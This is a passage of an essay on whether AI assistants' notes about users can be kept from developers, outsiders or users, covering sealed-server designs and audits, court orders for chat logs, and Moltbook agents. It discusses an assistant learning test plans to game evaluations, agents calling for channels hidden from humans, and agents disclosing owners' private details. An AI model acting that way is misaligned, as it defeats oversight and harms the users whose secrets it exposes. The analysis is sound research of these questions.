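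Outside evaluators could check much of this without reading real users' conversations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access where a specific safety question calls for it. An evaluator could invent a thousand users who mention wine and recipes, count how often the model's reasoning includes a suspicion that they are lying, and check whether its advice changes. These tests can show whether the company's own reading finds what it should, though not what happens in real conversations. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each omit some of the five measures the paper recommends disclosing, although each measure has been reported by at least one developer.

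### What the developers tell their models about concealment

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are public documents that describe how each company's models should behave.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude may decline to share information with a user but may not deceive them or pursue a hidden agenda. Anthropic also warns that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them. The rules for dealing with Anthropic are stricter. Claude should be open about its reasoning, shouldn't undermine legitimate oversight, and should write a chain of thought that reflects the real basis of its answer. Any notes Claude leaves for itself should be clear and respectful.

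The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat the hidden chain of thought as confidential. The model shouldn't reveal it to users or to programmers who build on the model, except perhaps as a summary. But by default the model shouldn't mislead users by lying or by deliberately withholding something that would materially change their understanding. It also may not adopt aims of its own, such as self-preservation or avoiding shutdown.

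Anthropic and OpenAI both let a model keep some of its thoughts from the user, but neither offers it a place to write that the company can't read. Anthropic emphasizes openness towards itself as part of Claude's character, while OpenAI relies more on ranked instructions and on forbidding the model to pursue aims that nobody has given it.

OpenAI's two rules about users conflict in the wine case. ChatGPT's suspicion that the user drinks more than they say is part of its confidential reasoning, but if that suspicion is the reason for a warning about a sleeping pill, knowing it would change how the user understood the advice. ChatGPT can mostly resolve this by telling the user the basis for its concern without reciting its reasoning: "You've mentioned wine in the evenings, and this pill is dangerous with alcohol. How much do you usually drink?" Anthropic's test leads to the same answer. Anthropic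 also asks for respectful notes, which is a reason not to save "Probably drinks more than they say" at all.

These documents describe what the companies want, but training doesn't guarantee it. Users also can't check compliance, because the evidence is in the text that the companies withhold.

### Overseers who deliberate in private

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), a survey of research directions, Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested that the people who oversee a powerful AI system may need privacy from the system while they deliberate. A system that followed the discussion could learn which arguments persuade which overseer, or adjust its behaviour before the overseers reached a decision.

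A company whose staff use its own assistant for email and meeting notes may reveal its test plans to that assistant. If Claude took the minutes while a team at Anthropic discussed whether it draws unfair conclusions about users, it would learn which conclusions worry the team and how they plan to test for them. The next test might then measure Claude's knowledge of the test more than its treatment of users.

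The overseers have a better claim to deliberate in private than the assistant has to keep a private store of observations, because other people can hold the overseers to account for what they decide. That remains true only if somebody can check their deliberations later. Like the Dutch case officers who wanted to exchange views undisturbed, they might use their privacy to hide poor reasons. A company could keep minutes of these discussions on a system that its models can't access and show them to a regulator on request.

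## Assistants built so that the developer cannot read them

Logging employees' access to users' conversations doesn't stop a developer from reading them. Apple and Meta have built systems intended to prevent their own staff from doing so. They built these systems to protect users, not AI models, but a store that only an AI could open would probably need the same technology.

Apple's system, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for the models on the user's device. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that nobody except the user, not even Apple's staff, may have access to the data. Meta's system, Private Processing, began in 2025 with features that summarize WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. In May 2026 Meta extended it to Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its assistant, Meta AI. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) promises that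 nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations.

### From the phone to a sealed server and back

WhatsApp encrypts messages between two people end to end, so only their phones can read them. An assistant's model is usually too large to run on a phone, and it has to read a question to answer it. Meta therefore decrypts the question inside a sealed part of its own server, called a *trusted execution environment*. The server's chips isolate this area so that even an administrator can't look inside. Other ways of hiding a question from the server either make the answers worse or run far more slowly, according to *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025).

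Suppose the user with the wine note opens Incognito Chat and asks whether a sleeping pill is safe after wine. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical description that the company updated in October 2026, explains what happens next. In simplified form:

1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. The relay hides the phone's internet address while Meta's system picks a server.
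2. The server sends proof of which software is running in the sealed area. The proof contains a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and the chip signs it.
3. WhatsApp checks that the fingerprint is on a public list that Cloudflare, an internet company, maintains. If it isn't, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the question with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed area have.
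5. Inside the sealed area, the model reads the question and writes an answer, which the system encrypts and returns.
6. The sealed area discards the question and the answer.

Meta gives approved outside researchers the programs that run in the sealed area to inspect, but does not share the models or their system prompts.

Web searches are an exception to the secrecy. If the model needs recent information, it writes a search query of up to 100 characters, which leaves the sealed area in readable form and passes through Meta to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and the user can see each query or turn searching off. But researchers can't read the model's instructions for writing queries, so they can't fully check how much of the conversation ends up in them.

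### Privacy and memory

The server keeps nothing between requests, so the phone resends the conversation with every new message. The conversation also disappears from the phone when the user leaves the chat, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026). The assistant starts each chat with no information about the user, so it can't build up a note like "Mentions wine most evenings since the separation".

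In *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, Christakis and Swire (2026) describe this loss of memory as what users give up for confidentiality. They contrast Incognito Chat with ChatGPT's temporary chats, which also stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI can read them and may keep them for up to 30 days. Incognito Chat is only one mode of Meta's assistant, and Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Meta can use ordinary conversations with the assistant to personalize content and advertising.

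Apple likewise promises to use the data only to answer the request and not to keep it. Axios points out that this can limit the history Apple has for personalization, and that the protection doesn't cover requests a user chooses to send to ChatGPT.

An assistant can keep a chat history that its developer cannot read. Confer is an independent assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that it runs entirely on open-source software and that users can verify which version is running. Goodin also reports that Confer encrypts stored conversations and that the key stays on the user's devices. The user can therefore return to old chats that the company can't read. Muffett, in *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, quotes Marlinspike's promise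 that nobody else has access, "not even me", and a plan to build Confer's technology into Meta AI.

A memory file could work the same way. If an assistant on such a system wrote "Probably drinks more than they say", the user could read and delete the note, but the company could not read it. This would meet most of the user's objections to ChatGPT's hidden profile.

### What outside reviewers found

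*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes the security firm's review of Meta's system before launch. The firm found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the chip took the software's fingerprint before the server loaded certain settings. A dishonest Meta employee could have used those settings to run extra code that copied every message, and phones would still have received the correct fingerprint. In another, an attacker who broke into a sealed area once could have reused that area's proof indefinitely on a fake server.

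Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits considered minor. Trail of Bits concluded that sealed processing can protect privacy if companies get many details right.

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) is another review, which Meta commissioned for its message-summary feature. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps no messages, but warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and Fastly not working together. Both reviews came out before Meta launched Incognito Chat, so they are better evidence about the underlying system than about the chat.

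TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public list of fingerprints in May 2026. A section's number should rise each time Cloudflare signs a new entry, and Meta says it updates some of the software weekly. Yet thirty sections were still at their starting number, and nobody had started the other ten. The finding casts doubt on whether outsiders could check the software at that time, though TechRepublic notes that it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chat.

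Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls Apple's design far better than many others, but points out that Apple could not keep its promise to leave no trace of the data if it also used the system for training. In 2026 Apple began running part of the service in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, users' devices will still trust only Apple-approved software, all of which Apple will publish for inspection. But equipment from Google, Nvidia and Intel now also has to work as promised.

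Even supporters of the technology have doubts about the chips. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author believes in sealed processing, says that new vulnerabilities are found in them every year. Meta acknowledges in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections, and that someone with physical access to a server might too.

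### Unreadable by whom?

Conversations in Incognito Chat are unreadable only to particular parties, and only as long as certain assumptions hold. The user has to trust a different set of people for each assumption.

| Party | What it could learn | What the user has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The whole chat, if the sealed area has a flaw or runs altered software | Meta has fixed the serious flaws, and outsiders check the software |
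| The chip makers, AMD and Nvidia | The whole chat, if they and Meta cooperated | They don't help anyone fake the proof |
| Cloudflare | Nothing directly | It keeps an accurate list |
| Fastly | The phone's internet address | It doesn't combine its records with Meta's |
| A search engine | The search terms | The terms don't reveal who the user is |
| Someone holding the user's phone | An open chat | The user has left the chat and kept no copy |

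Meta treats cooperation with the chip makers as "out of scope", meaning the system isn't designed to prevent it. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app that checks the proof, so the user has to trust the app as well.

How fully Incognito Chat is closed to Meta also depends on whether automated monitoring counts as reading. Meta runs safety checks inside the sealed area, using software it chose, on everything the user and the model write. No employee sees the text or the results of the checks.

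### Could a store be closed to everyone but the AI?

Incognito Chat may already keep a model's reasoning private for the few seconds it exists. If the model writes "Probably drinks more than they say" in its chain of thought, Meta can't read the remark, and the sealed area then discards everything. Users can export reports from WhatsApp on their use of Private Processing. These include the messages and the response, but Meta doesn't list the model's reasoning among the contents. A suspicion could therefore affect one answer without anybody seeing it, but it wouldn't be stored.

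A lasting store would need a key, but Claude, for example, has nowhere of its own to keep one, because Anthropic can copy the model and other software supplies its memories. The user can open the store if the key is on their phone, as with Confer, and the developer can open it if the key is on the developer's ordinary servers. The only serious option is to keep the key in a sealed area where neither of them can get at it directly.

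But a program in the sealed area has to use that key, and somebody has to decide which program may. If only the version that wrote the notes can open them, they are lost at the next update. If any version the developer approves can open them, the developer can approve one that prints them out. Publishing the software would let outsiders notice such a change. Requiring several independent organizations to approve each version would make the change harder, but those organizations could still agree to open the notes.

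Users have some protection against such changes because their phones check the software before sending anything. A model has no equivalent, because any statement that its notes are sealed, or even a report from a program that has checked, reaches it as text through software that somebody else controls. Claude is already in this position with the promise in Vincent's journal. An outside guardian could check on the model's behalf, but the model would have to trust the guardian.

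Even perfect encryption wouldn't stop people from questioning the model about its notes. To use the note about drinking, the system has to decrypt it and put it in the model's input, and the user can then ask, "Do you think I'm honest about how much I drink?" When asked directly, ChatGPT disclosed many details that its memory page left out. If logging in to the user's account opened the store, a developer who controls accounts could log in and ask too.

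The developer could train the model to refuse such questions, but a refusal can itself be revealing, especially if the model answers similar questions about the user's taste in films. Training a model to keep secrets from its user and its developer would also teach it the kind of concealment that monitoring its reasoning is meant to detect.

Existing systems avoid most of these difficulties because they protect the user, who already knows what they typed and can keep the key or let the company delete everything. A store for the AI alone would have to keep out both the user, whose device starts the conversation, and the company that runs the model, yet still work whenever they use the model. It could be hard to read, and reading it might leave evidence, but nobody could guarantee that only the AI could read it.

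### Notes on the user's own computer

Storing notes on the user's computer is a simpler way to keep the developer from reading them. Vincent's journal is stored this way, although Anthropic's servers still process the text of its entries. If the model also runs on the user's computer, no developer needs to receive anything.

The user, however, can open everything. Encrypting the journal would do little to prevent this, because the program that decrypts it for the model runs on a machine the user controls. The user could find the key or read the text the program passes to the model. A private code would have a similar problem, since the user could give the entry to another copy of the model and ask what it means.

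A computer could have a sealed area that its owner can't read. Few people would knowingly install a program that keeps opinions about them on their own laptop and hides those opinions from them. Those who did could still delete the file without reading it, which would give them some protection against a bad note, but they would lose the useful notes too.

### Investigating mistakes without reading chats

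Suppose an update causes Meta AI to tell some people that a sleeping pill is safe to take with wine when the combination is dangerous. A developer that keeps ordinary logs could search them, count the people who received the advice and warn them. Meta can't do this for Incognito Chat. The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward raised this concern in a BBC report, reproduced by Adomonline as *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot*. He thinks that questions to an AI should stay private, but warns that users are trusting it not to mislead them, and that neither they nor Meta can retrieve a conversation that has disappeared.

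Part of this problem arises because Meta chose to delete the chats, not because it sealed them. A Confer user who received bad advice could open the old conversation and show it to a doctor or a lawyer. Meta could let its users do the same and still be unable to read the chats.

Meta can also prevent some harm without seeing any conversations. The model is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs inside the sealed area can block others. Christakis and Swire explain that the system can also direct someone in a crisis to support, or temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around the rules. These checks miss ambiguous requests, role-play that hides a real intention, and conversations that slowly become harmful. Checks in ordinary assistants miss such cases too, but human reviewers can study those failures and improve the checks.

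A user who receives a harmful answer can report it, which sends that exchange to Meta. Reports are good at catching offensive or obviously wrong answers but much worse at catching plausible errors, because a person who believes the advice about the pill has no reason to complain. Someone using the assistant to plan a crime won't report the exchange either.

Testing with invented users can find some of the errors that nobody reports. If one answer in 10,000 contains a particular mistake, a tester would need to ask about 30,000 similar questions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers can use software to send that many, provided somebody thinks of the right kind of question. Meta couldn't identify the people who had already received the bad advice, but it could show a warning to everyone who opens the app.

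The sealed area could also release daily totals, such as the number of answers that its safety checks blocked. Meta would see from a sudden rise that something was wrong, without learning who had asked what. Meta currently hides the results of individual checks even from itself, and conceals how much data passes to the checking programs because that could reveal them. Releasing totals would weaken this secrecy slightly, mainly when the numbers are very small, but Meta would learn about widespread failures sooner.

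Companies may have mixed motives for building assistants they cannot read. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Blind Spot Is the Point* takes Incognito Chat seriously because it works against some of Meta's interests, by limiting what the company can know, monetize or hand over. Christakis and Swire point out that it also helps Meta, since lawsuits over harmful chatbots often depend on what the company knew. They expect responsibility to shift towards how companies design their models and safety checks. That seems right, but regulators would then need access to those designs, including the models and instructions that Meta now keeps private.

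A developer that can read chats won't necessarily respond well to them either. In the Tumbler Ridge case of February 2026, OpenAI had access to the conversations but failed to refer them to the police. The case led to wrongful-death suits against OpenAI.

For a single private chat, the user's gain in privacy may well outweigh these drawbacks. The user chose the mode, can see the assistant's answers and can report them. A sealed store of the assistant's own notes would be harder to justify, because the user can't report a note they have never seen. Software inside the sealed area could check for dangerous notes, but it would probably pass a note such as "Probably drinks more than they say", which threatens nobody but may be wrong.

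## Notes about users that reach the public

Even if a sealed server stops a developer from reading an assistant's notes, the assistant can still repeat them elsewhere. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, gave many agents a public place to do that. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that agents write the posts and people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, so an agent that posts on Moltbook may also sort its owner's files. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* lists a popular community for "affectionate stories about our humans".

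Suppose the user with the wine note connects their OpenClaw agent to Moltbook. Without any security breach, the agent could post there that its user says they drink one glass with dinner, and hint that it doesn't believe them.

### Calls for channels that people couldn't read

Some early posts objected to the human audience. According to Gizmodo, agents suggested building an encrypted platform where they could talk out of human view. One claimed to have built it, but its website appeared to be empty. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post that called for private spaces and complained that agents "perform for a public audience".

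The most famous examples are poor evidence that agents want privacy. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review traced the post Karpathy shared to a human pretending to be a bot. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, who checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Reason (2026) reports that a bot proposing a new language for agents belonged to a man selling an AI-to-AI messaging app.

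Agents probably did write some of the less famous posts. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, attributes these to the models' training data, which includes science fiction about scheming robots and forums where people often ask to continue in private messages. A model is therefore likely to write a request for a private channel on a forum for bots, whether or not the request reflects a goal.

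The agents already had direct messages, but anyone could read them. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz reports that its researchers, browsing like ordinary visitors, found a key to the site's database in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Moltbook had not set up the rules that should have limited what the key could access. The database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and 1.5 million tokens that would let an outsider post as any agent. Some of the conversations contained keys to paid OpenAI accounts. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's warning.

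### Who wrote the posts?

Wiz also found that people could post as agents by sending the site a simple request, and that the 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 owners. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of more than two million posts, acknowledges that outsiders can't determine whether a given account is an agent acting on its own, an agent following a person's directions, or a person.

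In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those influenced by people. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while human intervention will make its posts less regular. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest fell in between. Li could not trace any of six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a new religion, to a clearly autonomous agent.

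Timing is only a rough guide to whether an account is autonomous, because an owner can tell an agent to advertise an app every four hours and the account will look autonomous. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The accounts that posted irregularly returned first, as Li expected, but this may only mean that their owners were paying closer attention.

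An agent that posts on schedule also works from other people's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files setting out an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that agents also fetch a checklist from Moltbook, and that their behaviour shifted when the site changed its firm rules. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes MIT Technology Review, which described even the bot-written posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". The posts are therefore weak evidence of whether agents want secrets, but better evidence of what happens to owners' secrets, since a disclosure can harm an owner whatever prompted it.

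### What agents revealed about their owners

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, measured how often this happened. Owners have to claim their agents through a Twitter/X account, so the researchers could match 10,659 agents to their owners. They collected these agents' 44,588 posts from Moltbook's first week and had a Claude model flag those that revealed something personal about the owner. They excluded any kind of information that the agent's public profile already gave.

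The model confidently flagged 6,220 posts, or 14.0%. They came from 3,685 agents, so 34.6% of the agents had revealed something at least once.

| Subject | Share of all agents that revealed it | An example from the posts |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 27.3% | The owner develops Android apps |
| Location | 12.1% | The owner lives in Toronto |
| Relationships | 6.1% | The owner sometimes imagines living without their partner |
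| Habits | 4.6% | The owner gets a report at 6:25 every morning |
| Money | 4.0% | Courts had seized the owner's bank accounts |
| Health | 1.0% | The owner had spent years coming off a medicine |

Most of these disclosures are mild, such as the owner's occupation, which many owners would happily tell a stranger. Posts about health and money are much rarer but closer to a note like "Probably drinks more than they say".

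The researchers checked samples by hand and rejected 12% of the confident flags. But they had also left out 3,381 less certain flags, and most of the ones they checked from that group were real disclosures. The count of revealing posts is therefore more likely too low than too high.

It is less certain that the agents wrote the posts or that the posts were true. Luo and colleagues relied on documentation stating that people can't write posts themselves, but Wiz found that same week that they could. Some owners may have written about themselves while posing as their agents. An agent could also have invented an owner's troubles to make a better story, and the researchers couldn't check most of the details. They point out that 47.4% of the revealing posts had a negative or mocking tone, which doesn't suggest that owners had approved them. But a post about an owner's debts will sound negative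 even if the owner asked for it.

Agents also resembled their owners slightly in their subjects, mood and writing style. For each standard deviation of similarity, an agent was 1.32 percentage points more likely to reveal something. One plausible reason is that an agent picks up both its owner's habits and their secrets from everyday use. The researchers couldn't see the owners' instructions or conversations, so they present this as the explanation that best fits the evidence, not as proven.

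A simulation avoids doubts about who wrote the posts and whether they are true. For *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built an imitation of Moltbook with 2,533 agents and gave each agent about 97 invented facts about an imaginary owner. Over 25 simulated days, the agents wrote about 111,000 posts and replies, of which roughly 2,500 revealed something private. Replies did so 12.8% of the time when the previous reply had, compared with 1.6% after a harmless reply.

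The researchers call this social contagion, and they may be right, but the topic of conversation could explain part of it. More than 16% of the content in the community for introductions revealed something, compared with under 2% in some technical communities. Two revealing replies in a row may both be answering an invitation to talk about one's human, without the first having prompted the second.

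In a second experiment, the researchers put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the site. In some versions, they planted popular posts in which other agents chatted about their owners. Telling the agent not to disclose private information cut GPT-5's revealing messages from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only from 2,624 to 2,102. Newer models have since replaced both. An automated judge decided what counted as private, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound. The agents could also see their owner's entire profile, which made disclosure easy.

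Encrypting the agent's notes would not have prevented any of this, because the agent has to read its notes to use them. Keeping most of the notes out of its input when it writes for strangers would help more. For example, it doesn't need a note about wine to comment on a programming question.

### Court orders for users' conversations

Outsiders can also read conversations through a lawsuit, without a leak. The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 for using its articles to build ChatGPT, and other news organizations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's records to see how it used their work, so conversations of users who had no part in the dispute became evidence.

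Willison reports in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve its logs, including temporary chats and other records it had previously kept for only 30 days. People who had deleted a conversation could no longer rely on it being erased. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to retain those it had already saved.

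The newspapers then demanded 20 million conversations. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that a district judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objections in January 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of users' privacy but confirms that the company complied. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, the order covered de-identified logs. De-identification protects users from a casual reader, but someone who described their separation, town and employer in one conversation may still be recognizable.

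Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March the court ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs, from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The same order covered parts of the OpenAI president's journal. A human executive clearly has an interest in keeping a journal private, and the court still let the other side read the relevant parts, so an AI's journal is unlikely to get more protection.

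*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July the newspapers accused the company of hiding and destroying evidence. *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (CADE Project) says the allegation covers billions of conversations that OpenAI deleted or made unsearchable. The court dismissed some of the newspapers' claims in August. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November both sides were waiting to learn whether the judge would decide the main questions without a trial.

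These orders concerned logs, but a court could treat a saved memory or a hidden profile the same way. In a custody dispute, a former partner's lawyer might not need to approach OpenAI. People in a lawsuit generally have to produce relevant documents that they control, so the lawyer could ask the user for the contents of ChatGPT's memory page. Letting users read the notes about them can therefore make those notes easier to obtain in a lawsuit, but it also lets users delete a bad guess long before any dispute begins.

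### Is a chat with an AI privileged?

A *privilege* is a legal right to refuse to disclose certain conversations in court, such as what a client tells a lawyer in confidence. In February 2026, two American trial courts considered whether similar protection could cover work with an AI assistant.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges had used Claude to prepare ideas for his defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. A federal judge in New York let the prosecutors read this material. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic had warned users in its privacy policy that it could disclose their data to others, including the authorities. The judge left open whether the ruling would be different if a lawyer had told the client to use Claude.

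In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court protected what a woman had prepared with ChatGPT while representing herself in an employment case. The court relied on a separate rule that protects material prepared for a lawsuit. It found that typing the material into ChatGPT did not cancel that protection, because ChatGPT is a tool and she had not shown the material to her opponent. The rulings are compatible, and neither binds other courts. Neither would help the user with the wine note, who only wanted recipes and wasn't preparing a case.

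Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that society might need an "AI privilege", because people talk to ChatGPT as they would to a doctor or a lawyer. The idea remains a proposal. Its best precedent is *Jaffee v. Redmond*, a 1996 case in which the US Supreme Court protected a police officer's conversations with her therapist, along with the therapist's notes about them. The court reasoned that patients won't speak frankly if a court can later hear what they said, so refusing the privilege would produce little extra evidence.

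That reasoning fits AI less well, since many people already confide in ChatGPT without a privilege, though some may wrongly believe they have one and would say less if they knew they didn't. In dissent, Justice Scalia objected that people may get as much comfort from their mothers as from a therapist, yet no privilege covers those conversations. His objection applies even more strongly to a general-purpose assistant, which people use for therapy, tax returns and jokes. A narrower privilege could cover conversations in which someone seeks medical, psychological or legal help.

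The privilege would also have to cover the assistant's notes, as the therapist's privilege covers the therapist's notes. Otherwise a lawyer who couldn't demand the conversation about drinking could ask for the profile that summarizes it. The privilege should belong to the user. If OpenAI held it, the company could use its customers' privacy to hide its own mistakes. A user who held it could give it up, for example to show a jury the bad advice ChatGPT had given them.

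### When the company is sold

Character.AI, a companion service once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its users talk to invented characters, often about intimate matters, and families had sued the company over the deaths of underage users. A bankrupt company normally sells what it owns to pay its creditors, and conversations can be among its more valuable assets. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that 42 American attorneys general objected to the sale of these conversations.

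A buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, and the sale now needs court approval. Character.AI said in announcing the result that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

If the sale goes through, the buyer will become the developer. The service may look the same, but by the standard of contextual integrity, the information will have a new recipient. Someone who told a character about their separation in 2025 chose to trust one company and will have to trust another, which may have different plans for what they said.

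Deleting everything would solve this problem, but some users would lose a companion that they value and that remembers them. The company could instead transfer only the accounts of people who agree. Its exclusion of minors suggests that it can separate accounts.

If each user had held the key to their own conversations, the buyer would have received text it couldn't read. A store closed to everyone but the AI would offer less protection, because the buyer would also gain the power to approve software that opens it.

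### Whom secrecy from the public protects

People who disagree about whether the user or the developer should see an assistant's notes can usually agree that outsiders should not. The user and the developer both have good reasons to read a note like "Probably drinks more than they say", but an insurer or a former partner would mostly want to use it against the user. A wrong guess is also harder to correct once it is public, because the user can't change every copy.

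Existing rules and attitudes support protecting the notes more from outsiders than from the user or the developer. American law makes it harder for outsiders than for the client to get a therapist's private notes, and the ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed were warier of advertisers than of the AI platform. Someone who thinks Claude has its own interest in privacy can also support keeping the notes from the public, since publication would expose Claude's writing to the most people.

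But the protection belongs to the user. Suppose the user finds the wine note funny and posts it online, or shows it to a doctor. Few people would think the user needs ChatGPT's permission, as they would if the secrecy existed for the AI's sake. Privileges work in the same way. A client may reveal what they and their lawyer discussed, but the lawyer may not. On Moltbook, the agents revealed the information and their owners bore the consequences, so giving agents more control over what they disclosed would not have protected anyone's secrets.

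The user's permission doesn't cover the former partner, though, who may not want strangers to read about the separation.

### When outsiders have a good reason to read

Police investigating a crime sometimes need a suspect's conversations with an assistant, and a judge can decide whether they have enough grounds for a search. The police should seldom need the assistant's opinions. If the user caused a car accident, a message they sent that evening about a third bottle of wine would be relevant. The assistant's note that the user "probably drinks more than they say" would not show what happened that night, and a jury might give a computer's guess too much weight. The rule could therefore let investigators ask for the user's own messages first, and for the assistant's inferences only if they can explain what the messages don't show.

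Sealing the notes on the developer's side would not have helped Heppner, because agents searching for evidence found the Claude material in his possession. Routinely deleting the material before he knew of any investigation might have kept it out of the case, but deleting it after he knew could itself have been a crime.

Danger to others can justify disclosure without a court order, as it does for therapists. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over conversations about violence before the shooting, but had not told the police. Its staff could read the conversations and judged that they didn't warrant a report, so secrecy did not cause that failure. If the conversations had been sealed, the staff would have had nothing to report. If the company had deleted them after the ban, the victims' families would have found it harder to learn what it had known. A sensible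 threshold for disclosure would require a serious and fairly specific threat, which would rule out reporting a suspicion about someone's drinking.

Researchers have a weaker claim, because they can usually ask for permission. Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT histories that participants had chosen to donate. The Moltbook studies used public posts that the agents' owners had not chosen to donate. Luo and colleagues removed names from the examples they printed but quoted the posts word for word, so a reader might be able to find the owner with a search engine. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) masked personal details, passwords and similar secrets in the 232,000 posts they released, but they kept the agents' names and warn that they can't guarantee anonymity. Sealing an agent's notes after it had posted would not have protected these owners, and deleting the post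 would not have removed it from researchers' existing copies.

Outsiders also need records to hold a company accountable. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) describes an investigation into reports that Meta's agent showed users other people's bank balances. If Meta had kept no record of what Muse displayed, investigators would depend on screenshots from users who noticed.

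The newspapers had reason to demand as many as 20 million conversations, because the evidence might be rare. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of a million, that sample would contain about 20 examples, while a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. If OpenAI had sealed or deleted every conversation, the newspapers could still have tested ChatGPT with their own questions, but they couldn't have shown what it gave to real users.

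The newspapers did not need to know who those users were or what ChatGPT had noted about them. A court could have an independent expert search the logs and hand over only the passages that resemble published articles. The newspapers would then get their evidence without seeing unrelated conversations, such as one about wine and a separation.
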